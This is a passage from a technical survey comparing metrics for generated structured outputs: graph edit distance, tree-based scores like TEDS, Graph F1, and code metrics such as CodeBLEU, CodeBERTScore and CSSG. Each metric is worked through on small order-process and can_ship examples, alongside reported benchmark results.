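The figures for research papers may be optimistic, because the annotators edited the extracted graphs and had instructions to change as little as possible.

These numbers imply a low ceiling for exact edge matching. If the extractor's errors on the reference and on the generated image are independent, a perfect copy of the reference in Gemini's drawing style would have an edge F1 of only about 0.51, and the same graph drawn by Graphviz would get about 0.65. Both estimates would be higher if the extractor made the same errors on both images, or if the matching were path-aware. Even so, clean, standard drawings probably score higher for reasons unrelated to their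 structure.

The benchmark attributes the remaining edge errors mainly to ambiguity in the drawings. If so, some of the penalty is fair, since an arrow that stops short of a box can confuse a human reader too. But the annotators wrote down a graph for each of these images, so many of the missed connections must have been clear enough for a person to follow.

DiagramIR's rules never change, so the extractor's effect is easy to isolate. Agreement with people on overlapping elements was 0.38 when GPT-4.1 mini translated the code and 0.61 when GPT-5 did.

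Better extractors will reduce the problem. GPT-5.6's edge F1 of 81.1% on Guo and colleagues' diagrams suggests that current models can read many drawings well, though those diagrams are not directly comparable with figures from papers. Evaluators can also measure the extractor's precision and recall separately for each generator and report how many diagrams yielded no edges. If the generator can supply DOT or Mermaid code with the picture, scoring that code avoids extraction errors but doesn't detect arrows drawn badly in the picture.

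## Edit distance and shared subgraphs

Graph edit distance (GED) is another way to compare two artifacts in graph form. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes a node or an edge, and has a weight. GED is the lowest total weight of edits that turn one graph into the other.

The evaluator chooses how much each repair adds to the distance. Usually an insertion or deletion adds 1. Substituting one node for another adds 0 if the two count as the same and 1 if they don't. Reversing an edge takes two repairs, a deletion and an insertion. The set of repairs with the smallest total also determines which nodes correspond, so no separate alignment step is needed.

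Raw distances are hard to compare across graphs of different sizes. Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, point out that a distance of 1 is worse for a graph of 2 nodes than a distance of 2 is for a graph of 20. They divide by the cost of deleting one graph entirely and building the other from nothing:

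- normalised distance = GED(reference, generated) / (GED(reference, ∅) + GED(generated, ∅))
- similarity = 1 − normalised distance

Here ∅ is the empty graph. If every deletion adds 1 to the edit distance, each term in the divisor is the total number of nodes and edges in that graph.

### The order process with and without labels

The order process has five nodes and four edges, so the divisor is 18 for any version of the same size. The table gives the results when labels count, assuming the evaluator accepts the paraphrases, and when any node may match any other.

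| Change | Distance, labels compared | Similarity | Distance, labels ignored | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed edge | 2 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Paraphrased labels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing step | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Swapped labels | 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated process | 7 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.89 |

If we ignore labels, the process that charges customers before checking stock matches the reference perfectly. The unrelated repair-ticket process scores as well as the order process with one reversed edge, because moving a single edge turns the repair process's shape into the reference's.

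Comparing the labels helps, but the scores stay high. As with Smatch, the swapped labels count as two wrong labels rather than four wrong edges, so the score is 0.89. Two graphs that each have at least one node cannot score 0, because substituting a node counts as one edit, while deleting it and inserting another counts as two. A diagram with the right shape and five wrong labels would still score 0.72. The correct paraphrase would also score 0.72 if the program required labels to match exactly.

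### Why large graphs are a problem

Computing the exact distance is NP-hard. As with Smatch, how much one pair adds to the total depends on the other pairs, so the Hungarian algorithm can't solve the problem. There are 1,546 ways to pair up some, all or none of the nodes in two graphs of five nodes, and 53 billion for two graphs of 12 nodes. Programs can rule out most of these without checking them, especially when labels differ, but the number left to check still grows very quickly with graph size. A program that stops early can report the smallest distance found so far, which may be larger than the true distance.

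Sbodio and colleagues shrank their graphs to reduce the problem. Their data format stores every number and text value as a separate node, so they made each value a property of the node it describes and adjusted the edit costs to match.

### InstruBPM: any node can match any other

In *INSTRUBPM*, Çelikmasat, Özgövde and Aydemir (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to turn business process descriptions into DOT diagrams. They tested it on 180 descriptions from 15 business areas, taken from the same dataset as the training examples.

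They computed BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR (a text metric that gives credit for synonyms) on the complete DOT files. They note that spacing, attribute order, the graph's name and trailing semicolons all affect these scores even when the graph is the same. For structure they used the similarity formula above, which they call R-GED, and let any node match any other. Some of the results, out of 100, were:

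| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | R-GED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 83.1 | 94.4 | 92.8 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 2.9 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6 | 48.8 | 59.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7 | 49.0 | 63.7 | 43.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22.6 | 49.9 | 61.4 | 41.5 |

Qwen3-4B had the lowest BLEU and the highest R-GED of the untuned models. Its BLEU was a tenth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their R-GED scores were too close to separate.

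One of the fine-tuned model's 180 files could not be parsed, and the model's R-GED of 99.44 is what one zero and 179 perfect scores would give. Text and structure scores also diverged across the business areas. Customer support had the lowest BLEU, at 62.9, but an R-GED of 100. The area with the highest BLEU, at 87.4, was the only one with an R-GED below 100.

A diagram can have a perfect R-GED and still have the wrong steps, because this calculation ignores step labels. It also ignores the type of each gateway, the symbol where a process splits or joins, so replacing "do all of these" with "do one of these" doesn't change the score. Four practitioners who reviewed the fine-tuned model's diagrams generally found them clear and useful, but said the model sometimes misused gateways and gave steps overly generic names.

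The scores near 40 for the other models are harder to explain. The average diagram in the dataset has about 12 nodes and 13 edges. If any node can match any other, a generated diagram of that size would score 48 even if none of its edges matched. A serious attempt to diagram the same process should share many edges and score much higher.

The conversion from DOT to a graph may be responsible. In the published example, the fine-tuned model's file puts activities inside a cluster, DOT's way of grouping nodes. If the conversion skipped clusters, it might leave only the start, the end and the two activities next to them. Almost any file written in the dataset's style would then match its reference perfectly, while a full diagram of 12 nodes and 13 edges without a cluster would score 39. The gap between the fine-tuned model and the others would then mostly reflect formatting. The released code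 should make this easy to check.

### BPMN Assistant: merging equivalent labels first

*BPMN Assistant* (Licardo, Tanković and Etinger, 2026) made the opposite choice about labels. It compared how a model writes process diagrams in the authors' own compact JSON format and in BPMN's standard XML, using 60 short process descriptions, each with a reference diagram drawn by people.

Before computing the distance, they had GPT-5 mini replace labels that mean the same, such as "Submit Order" and "Send Order", with a shared token. They then set the cost of substituting one node for another:

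- 0 if the label and the type of element both match
- 0.5 if only the label matches, for example when a general task replaces a user task
- 1 otherwise

Insertions and deletions cost 1, and they used the same formula for similarity. The scores were:

| Model | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.69 | 0.72 |
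| Average of all nine models | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The formats differed more in reliability, with 2 unusable outputs out of 540 for JSON and 11 for XML.

An average of 0.72 indicates roughly how much repair the diagrams need. For two diagrams with 10 nodes and 10 edges each, it corresponds to an edit distance of about 11. The average doesn't show what is wrong, since a diagram of that size with a perfect shape and no correct labels would score slightly higher, at 0.75. The scores also depend on how GPT-5 mini merges labels, because merging two steps that differ in an important way would hide an error. Licardo and colleagues warn that the results do not guarantee correct business logic.

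The formats differed much more in a separate test of editing. The models received 40 requests to change an existing diagram, and a program and an expert checked whether each change had succeeded. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 50% of the requests with JSON and 8% with XML, although its similarity scores for new diagrams were 0.72 with JSON and 0.69 with XML.

GPT-5.1 scores about 0.41 in one process-model paper and 0.73 in the other. Both papers use the same formula, but their descriptions, prompts and edit costs differ. Ignoring labels can only make the distance smaller, so the difference in edit costs would normally shift the scores in the opposite direction. This is another reason to check how the InstruBPM files were converted.

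### Counting the outputs that are close enough

Sbodio and colleagues used normalised distance to test how well models extract facts from scientific papers about radiation damage in materials. They tried 168 combinations of model and prompt on 111 passages. They reported the share of passages with a distance of at most 0.1 or 0.2, rather than the average distance.

The threshold matters a lot. These are the results for three combinations that included worked examples in the prompt:

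| Model | Distance at most 0.1 | Distance at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.9% | 62.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3% | 67.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.9% | 66.7% |

The smallest model was far behind at the stricter threshold but ahead of Llama at the looser one. Its graphs were often close to the reference but seldom nearly identical to it.

The lowest scores need to be compared with what a system would score by extracting nothing. Fourteen of the 111 passages contained nothing relevant, so the correct answer for them was an empty graph. If two empty graphs count as identical, a system that never extracted anything would score 12.6%. Several combinations without worked examples scored exactly 12.6% at both thresholds, and the best combination without worked examples reached only 15.3% at the stricter threshold.

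The comparison required labels and values to match exactly. Sbodio and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises synonyms and correct facts the model added from its own knowledge.

### Tree edit distance and TEDS

A tree is a graph in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. If the order of the children is fixed, programs can compute the exact edit distance efficiently, even for fairly large trees. The edits are inserting, deleting and relabelling nodes. When a node is deleted, its children move up to its parent.

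Tables fit this description well. In HTML, a table contains a header and a body, each of these contains rows, and each row contains cells. *Image-based table recognition* (2019) used this to define TEDS, or tree-edit-distance-based similarity:

- TEDS = 1 − EditDist(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

Here |T| is the number of nodes in a tree. TEDS is still used, for example in *MORE* (2026), a benchmark for reading documents in many languages. As *PubTables-v2* (2025) explains, TEDS compares the text in matched cells by normalised edit distance, so a small spelling mistake lowers the score less than an entirely wrong value. A variant called TEDS-S ignores the text.

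Take a table of orders with a header row and two body rows:

| Order | Status |
|---|---|
| 17 | shipped |
| 18 | delayed |

Its tree has 12 nodes: the table, the header, the body, three rows and six cells. Leaving out the last row removes three nodes, so TEDS is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. If the model instead swaps "shipped" and "delayed", five of the seven letters in each cell are wrong, so the total cost is 1.43 and TEDS is 0.88. Both orders now have the wrong status, but TEDS-S is still 1 because, like graph edit distance without labels, it compares the layout and ignores the content.

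### Tree scores for JSON

JSON also has a tree structure, but unlike in a table, the order of the keys in a JSON object has no meaning, so a program should sort them before comparing ordered trees. Many JSON files also differ from tables in that they store a graph, with connections written as names that refer to other parts of the file.

Suppose the order process is a JSON file with a list of nodes and a list of edges. If each object, list and value counts as one tree node, the file has 30. Applying the TEDS formula with a cost of 1 for each changed value gives:

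| Change | Changed values | Tree score | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed edge | 2 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Swapped labels | 2 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Identifiers a–e changed to 1–5 | 13 | 0.57 | 1 |

The harmless change gets by far the lowest score. BLEU has the same problem with node identifiers. Tree distance therefore works well for JSON whose meaning lies in its nesting, but connections stored as references need a graph comparison.

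A tree score can be more informative than text overlap for hierarchical outputs. *VDE Bench* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that edit pictures of documents. It used a text-recognition program to turn each edited page into structured output, then compared that output with the reference using BLEU and a tree score similar to TEDS. For the best model, Qwen-Image-Edit, BLEU was 0.68 on English pages and 0.26 on Chinese ones, but the tree score was 0.85 on English and 0.90 on Chinese. A character-level score was also similar in both languages, so the drop in BLEU probably comes mostly from how BLEU splits Chinese text into tokens.

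Partial credit is not always useful, though. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to carry out operations on data structures and return the result in a fixed JSON format. Each task had one correct answer, so they scored responses as right or wrong. They also tried edit distances for answers shaped like trees or graphs, which gave extra information but applied to only a small subset of the tasks.

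### Trees for sewing instructions

Instructions written in ordinary prose can still have a tree structure. *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) represents a garment as a tree in which the leaves are fabric pieces, the internal nodes are partly finished components, and the root is the finished garment.

GPT-4o lists the pieces mentioned in each step of the generated instructions, and a program then builds the tree. The score is an F1 on small subtrees, not an edit distance. Each subtree consists of one component and the parts directly joined to make it, and it counts only if it matches exactly.

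Suppose the correct way to make a skirt is to sew the front to the back along one side, sew the other side, and attach the waistband. This gives three subtrees. If the generated instructions leave out the second side seam, they give two subtrees, and only the first matches, because the waistband is now attached to a different component. F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. Early mistakes therefore lower the score more than late ones, which Geiger and colleagues consider partly justified, since a wrong component makes later steps impossible to follow. But the score doesn't show whether those later steps were otherwise sound.

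Most garments can be assembled in several valid orders. Geiger and colleagues wrote grammar rules that generate the valid assembly trees, an average of 1,709 per pattern, and scored each output by its highest F1 against any of them.

They generated 176 sets of instructions for 22 patterns and counted the errors by hand. They also shuffled the steps of 22 of these sets, which made them impossible to follow. A good metric should have a strong negative correlation with the number of errors per step and should fall sharply after shuffling:

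| Metric | Correlation with errors | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree score | −0.599 | 0.512 | 0.272 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.179 | 0.377 | 0.322 |
| BLEU | −0.111 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
| BERTScore | −0.080 | 0.881 | 0.878 |

The correlations for BLEU and BERTScore were not statistically significant. Part of the tree score's advantage may come from its references, because the text metrics compared each output with a single handwritten set of instructions. But the references can't explain why BLEU and BERTScore barely changed when shuffling made the instructions useless.

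Agreement with people was much weaker. Twenty participants with sewing experience rated the instructions step by step. The tree score had a correlation of 0.23 with their ratings of whether a step made sense after the previous one, but only 0.05 with their ratings of whether the garment could be assembled. The method also needs instructions with labelled pieces and no more than two pieces joined in each step.

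### Shared subgraphs and Graph F1

Another way to compare two graphs is to find the largest part they share, rather than what has to change to turn one into the other. An induced subgraph consists of some of a graph's nodes and every edge between them. In a common induced subgraph, the matched nodes have exactly the same edges between them in both graphs. The maximum common induced subgraph is the one with the most nodes, and finding it is also NP-hard in general.

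Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, use this idea in WorfBench, a benchmark in which models break a task into steps and show which steps depend on others. Their score, Graph F1, works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every generated step and every reference step with Sentence-BERT, and discard pairs below 0.6.
2. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
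3. Find the maximum common induced subgraph of the paired steps and count its nodes, k.
4. Divide k by the number of generated nodes to get precision and by the number of reference nodes to get recall, then combine them into F1.

If the matching accepts the paraphrases, the order process gets these scores:

| Change | Shared nodes (k) | Graph F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | 5 | 1 | 1 |
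| Reversed edge | 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased labels | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing step | 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Swapped labels | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |

With the edge reversed, "check stock" and "charge card" can't both be in the shared part, so it leaves out one node. With the labels swapped, it leaves out both. No edge connects the remaining three steps, "receive order", "notify customer" and "ship order", in either graph. This counts as agreement, so the score is 0.60 even though every edge in the diagram is wrong. Requiring the shared part to be connected would reduce the score to 0.20.

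Graph F1 also counts nodes rather than errors. One wrong edge can remove a whole node from the match, but several wrong edges that all touch the same step remove at most one. The score falls when dependencies are wrong, but the size of the drop doesn't show how many are wrong. Later perturbation tests measure how the score behaves on larger workflows.

WorfBench also scores the steps as a list, by finding the longest sequence of matched steps that is in a valid order. GPT-4 averaged 67.3 on this score and 52.5 on Graph F1, and the other 2024 models showed a similar or larger gap. Qiao and colleagues conclude that planning a graph is harder than planning a sequence. But part of the gap may come from how the two scores are calculated. The order process with swapped labels would get 0.80 as a list and 0.60 as a graph for the same mistake.

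## Program code: syntax trees, data flow and dependence graphs

Unlike a flowchart, program code can be run, so an evaluator can give the generated program and the reference the same inputs and compare their outputs. This provides an independent check on any similarity score, because the score should be higher for programs that behave like the reference.

Take a short Python function that tells the shop whether it has enough stock for an order:

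```
def can_ship(stock, quantity):
    left = stock - quantity
    return left >= 0
```

### BLEU compared with tests

In 2021, most researchers still graded generated code by how closely it matched a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for running it instead. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. Their measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k generated programs is correct. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, then:

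- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If two of five programs pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 0.7. The final score is the average over all problems.

Chen and colleagues also computed BLEU for the programs that their model, Codex, wrote. On individual problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably, so the researchers concluded that a rise in BLEU may not mean that more programs work.

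Shared boilerplate inflates BLEU on code, as it does on DOT files. *CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) removes the most frequent n-grams in a collection of code before computing BLEU. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which applies the metric to driving-simulation scripts, gives 500 as the recommended number of n-grams to remove, with a workable range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++. Eghbali and Pradel reported that CrystalBLEU separated similar from dissimilar programs 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code.

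### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, kept BLEU and added three other scores:

- CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The keyword match measures single-token precision, counting keywords such as `def` and `return` five times as much as other tokens. It also applies BLEU's brevity penalty.

For the syntax match, a parser turns each program into an abstract syntax tree. Each node is a construct such as an assignment or a comparison, and its children are the parts of that construct. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the generated program's tree. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves before comparing the trees, so that names don't affect the score.

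The data-flow match records where each variable gets its value. In `can_ship`, `left` gets its value from `stock` and `quantity`. It replaces variable names with standard ones, then calculates the share of the reference's data-flow items that also appear in the generated program.

The default weights are 0.25 each. Ren and colleagues recommend 0.1 for each of the first two parts and 0.4 for each of the last two, because the resulting scores agreed slightly better with human ratings.

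Four altered versions of `can_ship` show how the parts behave. The first renames `left` as `rest`. The others replace `>=` with `<`, return `stock >= 0` instead of `left >= 0`, or shorten the whole body to `return stock >= quantity`. The reference has 17 tokens, nine subtrees and six data-flow items, one for each appearance of a variable. With the default weights, the scores are:

| Change | Effect | BLEU | Keyword | Syntax | Data flow | CodeBLEU |
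|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | None | 66.8 | 92.0 | 100 | 100 | 89.7 |
| Flipped comparison | Every answer is wrong | 88.4 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Wrong variable | Approves every order | 84.8 | 96.0 | 100 | 83.3 | 91.0 |
| Shorter body | None | 44.7 | 65.9 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 52.7 |

CodeBLEU penalizes the harmless variable renaming much less than BLEU does, and its data-flow match detects the use of the wrong variable. But the function that gets every answer wrong has the highest score. The syntax-tree match misses the changed comparison sign because it ignores the tree's leaves, and the data-flow match misses it because the same values still flow to the same places. The recommended weights raise this function's score to 98.4 and lower the correct short version's score to 51.1.

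The keyword scores above follow the printed definition. In Ren and colleagues' worked examples, the keyword match is within a point of BLEU, which suggests that their program also counts longer runs of tokens. Counting them would reduce CodeBLEU to 83.6 for the renamed variable and 94.3 for the flipped comparison, and widen the gap between them.

To validate CodeBLEU, Ren and colleagues had ten people rate code from three or four systems on each of three tasks. CodeBLEU's correlation with the ratings was between 0.970 and 0.979, and BLEU's was between 0.923 and 0.967. Each correlation was computed from system averages, so it is based on only three or four points. On all three tasks, both metrics ranked the systems in the same order as the human raters. These results provide little evidence on whether CodeBLEU distinguishes working programs from broken ones.

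CodeBLEU is also less useful for diagrams written as code. A DOT file has no variables that hold values, so the data-flow match has nothing to compare.

### CodeBERTScore

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) adapts BERTScore by using encoders trained further on a particular programming language. The encoder reads the request along with each program, but the score compares only the code's tokens, leaving out punctuation and other symbols except arithmetic operators. Taken literally, this rule also leaves out comparison signs, so the flipped sign in `can_ship` could affect the score only by changing the vectors of nearby words. CodeBERTScore's rank correlation with human ratings of Python code was 0.52, compared with 0.47 for chrF, the next best metric, and 0.35 for CodeBLEU. Its correlation with passing HumanEval's tests ranged from 0.32 in JavaScript to 0.55 in Java and was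 higher than CodeBLEU's in all four languages tested, though METEOR did about as well in Java and JavaScript.

### LoCaL: pairs that look alike but behave differently

Metrics can do well on ordinary test sets because programs that look alike often behave alike. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, built a benchmark called LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie") in which this is mostly untrue. It contains 3,117 pairs of Python programs of two kinds:

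- Mutated pairs (2,652). A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as deleting an arithmetic operator. On average, the two versions have a surface similarity of 0.92 but give the same output on only 9% of inputs.
- Optimised pairs (465). The second program is a faster version of the first, usually written by GPT-4. The average surface similarity is 0.64, and the outputs agree on 98.5% of inputs.

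Surface similarity here is the average of a text score and a syntax-tree score. Dristi and Dwyer measured behaviour with differential fuzzing, which runs both programs on automatically generated inputs and counts how often the outputs agree. They used 2,000 inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a full program, and repeated each run five times. GPT-4 wrote rules to keep the inputs valid, such as requiring a sorted list when the problem called for one, and the researchers checked those rules by hand.

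They compared four metrics with the measured behaviour. The fourth, CodeScore, is a language model that its developers trained on execution results to predict how similarly two programs behave. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, with 854 ordinary pairs from CodeScore's own test data as the baseline:

| Metric | Ordinary pairs | LoCaL | Optimised only | Mutated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
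| CodeBLEU | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

On LoCaL, all four metrics did worse than giving every pair a score of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5. The overall figures mostly reflect the mutated pairs, which make up 85% of the benchmark. If mutated and optimised pairs counted equally, CodeBERTScore's error would be 0.53, slightly lower than its error on ordinary pairs. CodeBERTScore gives almost every pair a high score, so its low error on optimised pairs is not evidence that it measures what the code does.

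Average error also penalises a metric for its scale, even if it ranks programs correctly. A separate test avoids this problem by comparing the scores of equivalent programs with those of two kinds of non-equivalent program:

| Metric | Equivalent | Solves a different problem | Mutated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
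| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four metrics score a working program with different code above a solution to a different problem, and CrystalBLEU separates the two especially well. But they all score a mutated copy of the reference that no longer works above the working program, CodeBERTScore somewhat above and the others far above. CrystalBLEU's ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent scores is 8.6 when the non-equivalent program solves a different problem, but 0.4 when it is a mutated copy. Removing common n-grams helps when two programs share only boilerplate, but a mutated copy shares nearly all its code with the reference.

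Dristi and Dwyer then retrained CodeScore on LoCaL pairs. Its error fell from 0.46 to 0.07 on LoCaL pairs from a source held out of training, and rose only from 0.44 to 0.48 on ordinary pairs. This is promising, but the model may have learned a shortcut. In LoCaL, nearly identical programs usually behave differently and less similar ones usually behave alike, so a model could do well by treating similarity as a sign of different behavior. A fairer test would also include small edits that preserve behavior and large edits that change it.

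### CSSG: comparing dependence graphs

A syntax tree shows how a program is written, but not which steps affect which others. A program dependence graph adds this information. Its nodes are the program's operations. A data edge connects an operation to another that uses its result, and a control edge connects a condition to the operations whose execution depends on it.

*CSSG* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two programs that differ only in whether `z` is `x + 1` or `y + 1`. Their syntax trees have the same shape, but their dependence graphs differ because `z` depends on `x` in one and on `y` in the other.

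CSSG compares programs in four steps:

1. A code-analysis tool called Joern extracts a dependence graph for each function.
2. The program joins these graphs through a shared root node and adds an edge for each function call.
3. It finds the graph edit distance between the two programs. The roots must match each other, functions can match only if they have the same name, and other nodes can match if their standardised labels are the same.
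4. It converts the distance to a similarity score with the same formula as Sbodio and colleagues.

A simplified graph of `can_ship` has six edges and six nodes: the root, the function, the two inputs, the subtraction and the returned comparison. If the labels distinguish one comparison sign from another, the flipped version scores 0.75, because matching the reference requires deleting and replacing the comparison and its two edges. The version with a renamed variable scores 1. The correct short version and a copy with only the function's name changed both score 0.67, still below the broken, flipped version.

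Lu and colleagues tested CSSG on CodeContests+, a collection of more than 13 million programming contest submissions. For each problem, they compared one correct solution with another correct solution and with an incorrect one. They used between 6,922 and 10,647 of these sets of three solutions for each language or pair of languages.

They measured the separation with Cohen's d, the average score of correct programs minus that of incorrect programs, divided by the typical spread of the scores, so a negative value means that incorrect programs scored higher on average. TSED, one of the metrics they tested, is an edit distance between syntax trees.

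| Languages compared | BLEU | CodeBLEU | TSED | CSSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ with C++ | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Python with Python | 0.027 | 0.086 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Java with Java | −0.028 | 0.018 | −0.020 | 0.046 |
| Average within a language | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.123 | 0.161 |
| Average across languages | 0.005 | −0.036 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

CSSG has the highest average in both settings and is the only metric with a positive value for every pair of languages. But BLEU and CodeBLEU score higher when the reference pair is C++ and Java (0.091 each against 0.068), and CSSG's lead over TSED on Python is negligible.

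All of these differences are small. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a Cohen's d of 0.223 means a randomly chosen correct program outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one about 56% of the time. For Java, the figure is 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Dependence graphs improve on text and syntax, but a CSSG score doesn't reliably indicate whether an individual contest solution is correct.

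### Why similar structure doesn't mean the same behaviour

Contest problems are hard for these metrics partly because there are many ways to solve them. To find the smallest number in a list, one program may sort the list and take the first item, while another may go through the list and remember the smallest number so far. Their trees, data flows and dependence graphs all differ, yet they return the same answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on recovering source code, lists an even stricter method that requires two programs' dependency graphs to be isomorphic. That method would reject the short version of `can_ship`.

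Incorrect solutions, however, may be almost identical to correct ones. If `can_ship` used `>` instead of `>=`, it would fail only when an order needed exactly the remaining stock. CodeBLEU would give this version 96.1, the same as the one that gets every answer wrong, because each changes one sign. Such small edits also misled two code encoders in tests by Nikiema and colleagues.

Better graphs can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

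### When tests are costly or incomplete

Supporters of similarity scores reply that running the code is often impractical. Someone has to write the tests, and Zhou and colleagues note that untrusted code needs an isolated environment. Lu and colleagues add that evaluators may need to score a fragment that can't run alone, or a program that a model is still writing.

The need to score code fragments favors text metrics over structural ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that the first line of a loop may be a useful suggestion even though it doesn't parse without the rest, so CodeBLEU can't fully score it. RUBY, an older metric, was designed with this problem in mind. According to *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), RUBY compares dependence graphs when it can build them, and its other components compare syntax trees and token sequences.

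Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the code is correct. If the stock and the quantity are random whole numbers from 0 to 99, they are equal only 1% of the time, so eight random tests would have about an 8% chance of detecting the `>` error. Two thousand would almost certainly detect it, but a score based on the share of matching outputs would still be about 0.99, even though the shop would refuse every order for all of its remaining stock. A good test set needs to include such boundary cases deliberately.

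Writing tests has become easier, however. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to test whether models had reproduced the behaviour of functions from their training data. For each function, the agent set up a working environment, replaced outside services with stand-ins and generated ten inputs. It reached a conclusive result for about 90% of functions, compared with 12.8% for a method without agents. The average time ranged from two minutes per Python function to five per Rust function.

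Meeus and colleagues then checked how well metrics that need less computation predicted the agents' results on Python functions. None had a correlation above 0.53. When they set each metric's threshold to wrongly accept 1% of the functions that behaved differently, text scores correctly accepted 26–29% of those that behaved the same, and the best language-model judge accepted 68%. CodeBLEU, TSED and embeddings did substantially worse than the judges. These percentages are approximate because fewer than 100 functions met the standard for behaving the same.

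A judge is therefore a reasonable substitute when running the code takes too many resources. However, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that superficial changes to the code raised or lowered the scores given by every judge they tested, across five programming languages. Asking the judge to write test cases first did not solve the problem.

Evaluators can also report similarity scores and test results together. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, reports pass@1 alongside text similarity, exact matches on the first line and a judge's ratings. Text similarity can show how closely a suggestion follows the expected code, while the tests behind pass@1 show whether it works.

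### SQL queries

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, raises the same issues on a smaller scale. Evaluators can require a generated query to match the reference exactly, or they can run both queries and compare the results. Suppose the shop's database contains two orders, number 17 (shipped) and number 18 (delayed), and the reference query finds the delayed ones:

```
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE status = 'delayed'
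```

| Generated query | Correct? | Exact match | Same result on this database |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT o.id FROM orders AS o WHERE o.status = 'delayed'` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `SELECT id FROM orders WHERE status <> 'shipped'` | No | No | Yes |
| `SELECT MAX(id) FROM orders` | No | No | Yes |

The correct query fails exact match because it uses a short name for the table. Comparing the queries' results accepts all three, because each returns order 18. If order 19 is added with the status "cancelled", the second query returns orders 18 and 19 and the third returns only 19, which exposes both errors. The comparison should also ignore row order unless the request specifies one, since SQL doesn't otherwise guarantee it.

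## Combining whole-artifact and part-level scores

Evaluators can run a program or a query to see whether it works. They usually can't do this with a diagram, so they often combine several imperfect scores. A whole-artifact (global) score covers the entire output. Examples are BLEU on the full file, an exact-match test and a language model's overall grade. A part-level (local) score counts nodes, edges or other pieces.

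An exact-match test gives zero to both the order process with one reversed edge and the version with swapped labels, and it doesn't locate the error in either. Part-level scores show where the errors are, but they can stay high when the artifact as a whole is broken. In a chain of 20 steps, one missing edge leaves edge F1 at 0.97, even though no order can get past that point.

### Sums, products, gates and profiles

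There are four common ways to combine scores:

- Weighted sum: multiply each score by a weight and add the results, with weights that add up to 1.
- Product or minimum: multiply the scores together, or keep only the lowest.
- Validity gate: check whether the file parses before scoring anything else.
- Profile: report the scores side by side, with no single number.

For the order process, combining BLEU, node F1 and edge F1 gives:

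| Change | BLEU | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered lines | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Reversed edge | 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
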